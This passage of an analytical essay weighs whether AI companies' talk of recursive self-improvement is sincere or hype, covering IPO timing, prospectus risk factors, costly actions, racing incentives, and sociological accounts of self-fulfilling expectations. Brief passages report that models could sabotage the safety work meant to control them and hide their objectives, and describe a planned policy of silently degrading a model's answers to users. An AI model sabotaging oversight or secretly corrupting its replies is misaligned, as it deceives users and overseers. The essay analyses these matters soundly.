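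Salvaggio also traces how the claim spreads, noting that days after METR's report on Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within "a couple of months". Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report, which makes it sound less independent than it was, because METR took no payment beyond free use of the models.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI is driven by overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that the race harms marginalised people and concentrates power in the name of benefiting humanity. Gebru and Torres object to the beliefs themselves, so their criticism would apply even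 if company leaders were sincere.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments that fear superintelligence may try to confine powerful AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. This too could happen even if everyone involved were honest. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is advancing rapidly but doubt the most dramatic forecasts.

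### Checking the dates

Those who see the claims as salesmanship often point to timing, particularly that of the June essay. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and the essay appeared three days later. Fortune (2026) and InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) both noted that the appeal for a possible pause coincided with a planned stock market listing.

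| Date in 2026 | Statement about self-improving AI | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Anthropic reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI research; Jack Clark's 60% forecast appears the same week | |
| Late May | | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion |
| 1 June | | Anthropic submits its draft prospectus |
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself* | |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on slowing down | |
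| 26 October | | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay on slowing down | |

The essay can't have raised the price in the May funding round, which SmarterX says came just before the filing. Clark's forecast, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 7 May, could have helped with that round. But Anthropic publishes often and has raised money repeatedly, so many of its statements would fall close to a fundraising event whatever its motives.

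The warnings continued after the money had arrived. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period that would slow Anthropic's own research. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, since a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

The success of the listing doesn't show that the warnings worked as advertising either. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on their first day, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows. But investors could also see that Anthropic's revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year, which would attract them to almost any company.

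### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus is better evidence than the timing, because American law can hold a company liable for misleading statements in it. If Anthropic used talk of danger to attract investors, the prospectus would be an obvious place to do so.

Anthropic's S-1 filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also says that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage the work meant to control it. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

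Companies have a legal reason to include such passages, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. Anthropic's list of risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long, so length shows little about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

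Mowshowitz had the opposite impression of the same document. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Yet it presented self-improving AI as central to beating its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic sold investors on the power of self-improvement, not its dangers. That supports the suspicion that claims about capability help raise money, but counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe is aimed at investors.

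Anthropic still made the danger part of its appeal. It presented its listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The proposal is reasonable whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. It is harder to show that talk of an explosion distracts people from present harms. The surveys described earlier suggest that it hasn't distracted AI researchers, though politicians and journalists may be easier to distract.

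### Beliefs that came before the business

Some leaders held these views before they co-founded their AI companies. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The magazine article *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* raises the suspicion about market leaders and pauses, but concludes that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere" because they have worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

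This history makes it very unlikely that they invented the idea as a marketing device. It is weaker evidence about their present forecasts, because a person can sincerely believe for twenty years that superintelligence is possible and still have a financial reason to say that it is two years away.

### Actions that cost money

A company's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its words, but only if a company that didn't believe in an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to take them. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company believes in one. If 80% of believing companies and 60% of the others would take a certain step, seeing the company take it raises that chance only to 57%. If 30% of believing companies and 2% of the others would take the step, seeing it raises the chance to 94%.

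| Action | Cost | Would it make sense without the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Federal customers and a long court case | Yes, for a company that objects to the uses in question |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from general sale | Lost sales | Yes, because of the model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with AI research | Very little | Yes, because it hinders competitors |
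| OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | Lost research time | Yes, because agents had compromised its systems |
| Anthropic offers to pause if its rivals do | Nothing until they agree | Yes, if it expects to keep its lead |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Lost time in the race | Hardly, except as publicity |

The Pentagon dispute was probably the most expensive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic clearly accepted a large cost for a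 principle, but that principle makes just as much sense to someone who thinks AI will improve slowly.

The restriction on Fable 5 is the reverse case, since Anthropic explicitly cited recursive self-improvement but gave up almost nothing. It planned to weaken the model's answers to certain AI research questions without telling users, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic walked the policy back after widespread criticism.

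Keeping Mythos Preview from the public brought Anthropic attention as well as costs, and such a restriction can be both prudent and good advertising. The Constellation analyst mocked Anthropic for having cornered the market in models "too good for public consumption".

The six-week delay is the most informative item in the table because Anthropic acted alone and said it wanted to slow frontier AI development. But the delay was short, and outsiders can't tell how much work continued during it.

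Calls for regulation are also ambiguous evidence of sincerity. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that ruin small ones, so they may welcome such rules. Amodei's proposed waiting period is unusual because it would apply to companies that advance the frontier and let those behind them catch up. A leading company that supports it therefore risks losing its lead, but only if legislators adopt the proposal.

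### Believing what pays

Sincerity and self-interest can go together. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Someone who wants a claim to be true may accept the first decent argument for it and scrutinise arguments against it more closely. The evidence on self-improving AI is ambiguous enough to allow this. An employee whose shares will gain value if progress is rapid can sincerely interpret a period of rapid improvement as the start of an intelligence explosion, while a sceptic with no stake in the outcome sees a one-time gain.

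Investors hoping for a hundredfold return have reason to prefer founders who expect to transform the world, and a founder who really expects it will probably be more persuasive than one who is pretending. The companies that get the most money will then tend to have sincere leaders, even if the investors care only about profit and don't change anyone's mind. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay.

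Some details fit this mixture better than they fit deliberate hype, because a company willing to say anything for a higher valuation would have exaggerated its progress. Anthropic wrote in the essay that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" and cautioned readers about its own eightfold figure for code. In August, it also chose not to publicise a private estimate that AI had almost doubled the pace of its research.

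The companies' motives don't show whether the hypothesis is true. A drug company profits if its drug works, but regulators demand trials rather than assume the drug is useless. Williams adds that many people who expect superintelligence soon don't work for AI companies, and that these companies sell technology that demonstrably works, unlike the fraudulent blood-testing firm run by Elizabeth Holmes. Sincerity doesn't show that the hypothesis is true either, since sincere people have predicted thinking machines too early for decades.

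Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a company's claims. Readers can accept a computer-checked proof from OpenAI without trusting the company. But the evidence that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is largely secret, so readers have good reason to consider how the company's interests may have influenced what it published.

### The effect on charity

The hypothesis has also influenced people with no shares to sell. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 podcast interview by Into AI Safety, Thorstad said philanthropic movements had redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety. He was referring mainly to effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. He said the money had gone to "very expensive salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford" instead of to charities that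 can save a life for about $5,000.

The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, looked up figures for 2024 and estimated that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety and that all funders together gave about $180 million. The total is below Thorstad's range, though giving may have grown since. Open Philanthropy also gave about $280 million to global health and related causes, so AI safety had not replaced those causes.

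The possible loss is still serious. At $5,000 a life, $136 million would save about 27,000 people if health charities could use the extra money equally well and the donors would otherwise have given it to them.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long divided its money among causes because it is unsure which assumptions are right. It also favours neglected problems. Private investors put about $150 billion into AI in 2024, more than 800 times the amount Haimes counted for safety. To match the 27,000 lives, a year of the foundation's AI grants would only have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 300,000.

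Nobody can measure whether the grants meet even that standard, low as it sounds, whereas researchers can count deaths from malaria. Thorstad argues that people who care so much about the value of each extra dollar should need strong evidence before moving money away from proven charities. Some grants might even have increased the danger. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, which went on to lead the AI race.

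Thorstad also complains that people now use the term "AI safety" mostly to mean preventing extinction. Militarised AI and the theft of information by foreign governments are safety problems too, but he thinks it is now hard to attract money and attention to them. A donor could correct this while still supporting AI safety, by funding work on those problems.

It is also unclear how much of the spending depends on the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad calls it one of the most influential arguments for existential risk from AI, but says its popularity was fading by about 2021, as other arguments for worrying about AI improved. Donors who stopped believing in an intelligence explosion might therefore keep funding AI safety for those other reasons.

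## Why do people who doubt the hypothesis still act as if it may be true?

Some people at frontier companies don't expect an intelligence explosion but help build the systems that are supposed to start one. They may fear losing to a rival, be following other people's plans, or wrongly think all their colleagues expect one. They may also have seen evidence that makes them less sure of their doubts.

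### Racing under doubt

Suppose that staying in the race costs a company 5 units, and that missing an intelligence explosion would cost it 100. Staying out then has the higher expected cost if the company's leaders put the chance of an explosion above 5%. Leaders who put it at 10% would race, just like leaders who put it at 90%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why doubt alone may not slow a company down.

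Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reasoned similarly on a podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in building too slowly if superintelligence came early. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a far greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for the equipment. Such uses reduce how much a company would lose if the bet failed. If it could recover half of its 5 units, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and if its AI products already paid for themselves, it would stay in the race at any probability.

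Missing an intelligence explosion might seem like an enormous loss to someone who expects the winner to keep its lead. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain too much power. One former company researcher feared that the winner would permanently control the future of AI.

The 5% threshold holds only if racing is certain to avoid the loss. If racing gives a company only a one-in-four chance of avoiding it, the expected saving falls from 100 units to 25, and the threshold rises to 20%.

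Racing could also make an explosion more dangerous, because hurried companies have less time to test their systems. Suppose one more company in the race adds 5 percentage points to the chance that an explosion ends in a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units. The added expected loss of 50 units cancels half of the benefit of racing and doubles the threshold to 10%. If the company adds 10 points, the benefit disappears.

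Under an agreement to stop, a company loses nothing to its rivals if they stop too, so it only has to fear that one of them secretly continues. The better it can check whether they have stopped, the less it has to fear.

| Assumption | Chance of an explosion above which racing pays |
|---|---|
| Racing is certain to avoid the loss | 5% |
| Racing avoids the loss one time in four | 20% |
| Racing adds 5 points to the risk of a disaster costing 1,000 | 10% |
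| Racing adds 10 points to that risk | Never pays |
| Rivals agree to stop, with a 25% chance that one secretly continues | 20% |
| Rivals agree to stop, with a 5% chance that one secretly continues | Never pays |

The disaster rows include harm to everyone, but a company's owners can't lose more than they have. If they count a disaster as a loss of only 100 units, an extra 5 percentage points of risk raises their threshold from 5% to 5.3%. They might therefore race when the public would want them to stop. The example also leaves out what a company could gain by winning. Winning is easier when rivals have stopped, so an agreement to stop would need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

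AI companies provide direct evidence of this mechanism. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that rivals who cut corners push even a responsible company to speed up. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he takes the hypothesis seriously, so his statement is evidence that companies feel pressure to race, but not that this pressure makes doubters race. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence that people race despite doubt, because he was unsure when superintelligence would come.

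### Promises that become requirements

An expectation can also constrain people who never made such a calculation. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements for the people developing it. He studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

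Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that usually starts with a vague promise:

1. Someone describes what a technology might make possible.
2. Developers and funders turn this into specific things the technology has to do.
3. Those requirements justify a project with its own money and staff, which gives the work some protection.
4. The project's results lead to new promises, and the cycle starts again.

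The gap between promise and reality doesn't always shrink with each cycle. Expectations can also collapse suddenly and stop coordinating people, then grow again in a different form.

The social scientists who study these effects call their field the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of work on it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises Borup, Brown and colleagues' view that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes expectations as especially important before a technology has proved its value, when developers still need investors to keep paying.

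OpenAI's automated researcher fits the cycle well. Altman called the system "plausible", and within months it was the company's "North Star", with a target date of 2028. An engineer on that project has a deadline whether or not she expects an intelligence explosion. If she doubts the goal, she has to persuade her managers to change an existing plan, which is harder than questioning a prediction.

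Researchers can also adopt a fashionable term without changing their work. Borup and Konrad note that "nanotechnology" became an umbrella term for existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Similarly, a team that has automated parts of model training for years could start calling its work RSI to attract money, even if no one on the team has changed their mind about the singularity.

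Barkett compared 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei and found that both men present AGI as inevitable and their own companies as central to a good outcome. But he studied only the texts, so his comparison can't show whether employees or investors believed these claims. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI keep attracting money because they are too far in the future to check. This argument fits talk of transforming civilisation better than it fits OpenAI's goals, which have dates.

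### The example of Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known technological forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Mollick (2006) argues that the law seems so accurate partly because Moore and others kept revising it as the industry changed.

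Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the forecast. Chip companies later built their production schedules around the trend, and Mollick thinks foreign competition played a critical part in keeping up the pace. Moore came to call the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In a passage quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he explained that everyone in the industry knew a company would fall behind if it left the trend.

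Intel also had a practical reason to promote the law. It could keep shrinking its transistors only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates therefore set up national and international roadmaps for the whole industry. Even a supplier that doubted the trend had a reason to follow the roadmap, since its customers were planning their next products around it.

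Historians disagree about how much the expectation contributed to the trend. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks the trend was inherent in the materials, with David Brock, who compares it to a law that the industry's leading institutions agreed to pass. If Kelly is right, people could have done little to speed up the trend.

Parts of the AI industry, like the chip industry, have to plan around somebody's forecast, because data centres and power stations take years to build. Researchers plan this way too. One researcher at a frontier company, who assumed for planning purposes that METR's time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, told Field and colleagues that if this was true, "you can put it on a calendar".

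The comparison with Moore's law is weaker for self-improvement. Chip companies could count transistors and publish a shared roadmap, but AI companies have no agreed measure of self-improvement and keep their best methods secret. Moore's law also had decades of data behind it when companies relied on it most, while METR's evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic covers about a year.

Chip companies kept to Moore's law by putting in ever more research effort. The greatest difference with an intelligence explosion is that AI would have to supply the extra effort. If companies have to keep adding people, chips and money to sustain AI's progress, that progress resembles Moore's law more than an intelligence explosion.

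In the equation from the second section, belief can increase the research effort, R. If investors' enthusiasm doubles R and λ is 0.7, software improves about 62% faster (2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62). But enthusiasm doesn't make ideas easier to find, so it doesn't affect β or whether r is above 1.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy to scenarios about AI, arguing that people respond to their interpretation of a technology more than to the facts about it. Merton's example, from 1948, was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Belief alone can ruin a bank because its survival depends on what its customers do, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how hard the research is. Belief could therefore bring automated research sooner and speed up progress for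 a time, but it couldn't make the cycle of AI improving AI sustain itself.

Belief in an intelligence explosion could make AI's self-improvement look self-sustaining. A company that expects an explosion buys more chips, its models improve faster, and people then treat the faster improvement as evidence of an explosion. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Tadepalli suspects that extra computing for experiments helped Anthropic's models improve faster.

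### Silence and misread consensus

People may also go along with a belief they doubt because they overestimate how many others hold it. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, but each keeps quiet because they think the others accept it, and their silence looks like agreement.

Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described an early case in 1931, after surveying students at Syracuse University. Many fraternity members were personally willing to admit students from minority groups but thought their fellow members would object. In a study published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5 and the average student's at about 7. Both figures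 can't be right unless many students misreported their own feelings.

Prentice and Miller also followed some students over a term. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was normal, while the women's did not. A mistaken belief about what others think can therefore become partly true as people adjust to it.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. An engineer who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 3% might hear managers discuss it seriously, see nobody object, and conclude that she is the only doubter. To show that this happens, researchers would have to ask staff what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe, then compare the answers.

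Field and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their participants generally said that colleagues held views similar to their own, but pluralistic ignorance would make those impressions unreliable. One company researcher spoke openly in an interview about colleagues who don't believe in AGI, which suggests that doubt isn't completely hidden. At universities, some people fear ridicule and may be hiding belief instead.

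Reporting from inside the companies describes public behaviour better than private belief. In 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party. A doubter might well join in and assume that everyone else means it, but readers can't tell from the report how many people did so.

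Resignation statements don't help much either. People who leave because they fear catastrophe have a reason to warn the public, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. People who leave because they find the talk of superintelligence silly have less reason to speak publicly, and may not want to offend a future employer. Ethnographers, who spend long periods with the groups they study, could hear more of what staff say in private, but secretive companies have little reason to let them in. For now, the evidence for pluralistic ignorance at AI companies comes from studies of other groups.

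### A working assumption

An expectation can also become part of people's daily work, so that they act on it without thinking about whether it is true.

Shared vocabulary makes it easier for people to act as if the hypothesis may be true even when they doubt it. Field and colleagues found that participants used terms such as "takeoff", "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in similar ways. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it would naturally follow from automating AI research, although they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. The interviewer had given them definitions, which may have encouraged them to talk this way. Still, a team that regularly asks what will happen "after takeoff" can spend a whole meeting on plans without asking whether a takeoff will happen.

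Safety rules have a similar effect. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for dramatically faster AI research, so employees have to measure the pace, write the risk report and answer METR's criticisms. Employees must also schedule the company's 14-day wait before using a frontier model for research. They could all be sceptics. These procedures are poor evidence of what the staff believe, because prudent preparation for an unlikely event would look the same.

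Pay gives doubters another reason to stay at AI companies. Suppose a company grants an engineer $4 million in shares, and she receives a quarter of them after each year of work. If she resigns after one year because she thinks the company's forecasts are absurd, she gives up $3 million. The shares might also rise because investors believe in an intelligence explosion, even if she doesn't. She can reasonably stay, work hard and keep her opinion to herself.

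OpenAI has linked pay to its mission more directly. In a 2020 profile for *MIT Technology Review*, Hao reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed the company's charter, which commits it to making AGI benefit everyone. An employee could follow the charter without expecting AGI soon, but might avoid questioning its premise for fear of lower pay. Hiring probably strengthens all these habits, because believers are more likely to apply.

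The interviews and Hao's reporting show that some of these practices exist at AI companies. Measuring their influence would be harder, because the same people also worry about rivals and consider new evidence.

### When doubters respond to the evidence

Social pressure may explain less than it seems to, because the evidence has also shifted in the believers' favour. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in society's decisions. His argument doesn't depend on misjudging what colleagues believe or on having a financial stake in AI.

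Evidence can change what a doubter does even if she still thinks an explosion is unlikely. In the racing example, someone who gave an explosion a 2% chance would stay out, and someone who gave it a 10% chance would join in. To move from 2% to 10%, she would only need evidence a little over five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The mathematical proofs and METR's report together might move a reasonable person that far, though they wouldn't persuade everyone. Salvaggio, who says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, remains sceptical.

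This explanation fits people who changed course in 2026 better than it fits older habits. When Hao reported on OpenAI's charter and pay in 2020, AI systems could do almost no useful research on their own. Zuckerberg and Pichai also made their remarks before the acceleration that METR measured. Later evidence may have strengthened these habits and bets, but it can't have started them.

The explanations predict different reactions to future events:

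| Why doubters go along | What would support this | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They fear losing to rivals | Companies slow down once they can verify that rivals have done so | They keep racing under a reliable agreement |
| A promise has become a requirement | Goals survive poor results, perhaps with easier definitions | Companies quickly drop goals that look unrealistic |
| They misread their colleagues | Staff greatly overestimate how many colleagues expect an explosion | Their estimates are accurate |
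| It is part of the job | People act differently after changing jobs, while their forecasts stay the same | They keep acting on the hypothesis after leaving |
| The evidence has moved them | Their forecasts and plans follow new results in both directions | Good results change their plans but bad results don't |

A slowdown in AI progress would be especially useful for showing why people act as if the hypothesis may be true. If Anthropic's models went back to improving at their earlier, slower pace for a year, people who had responded to the evidence should lower their forecasts and argue for smaller budgets. People who feared a rival would wait for the rival to cut back first. A company committed to building an automated researcher by 2028 might keep the goal but change what counts as an automated researcher.

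An outside organisation could test for misread consensus now by running an anonymous survey of a company's staff. It would ask how likely they consider an intelligence explosion and what they think their typical colleague would answer. If the estimates they attributed to colleagues were much higher than their own, publishing both might be enough to get the doubters talking.
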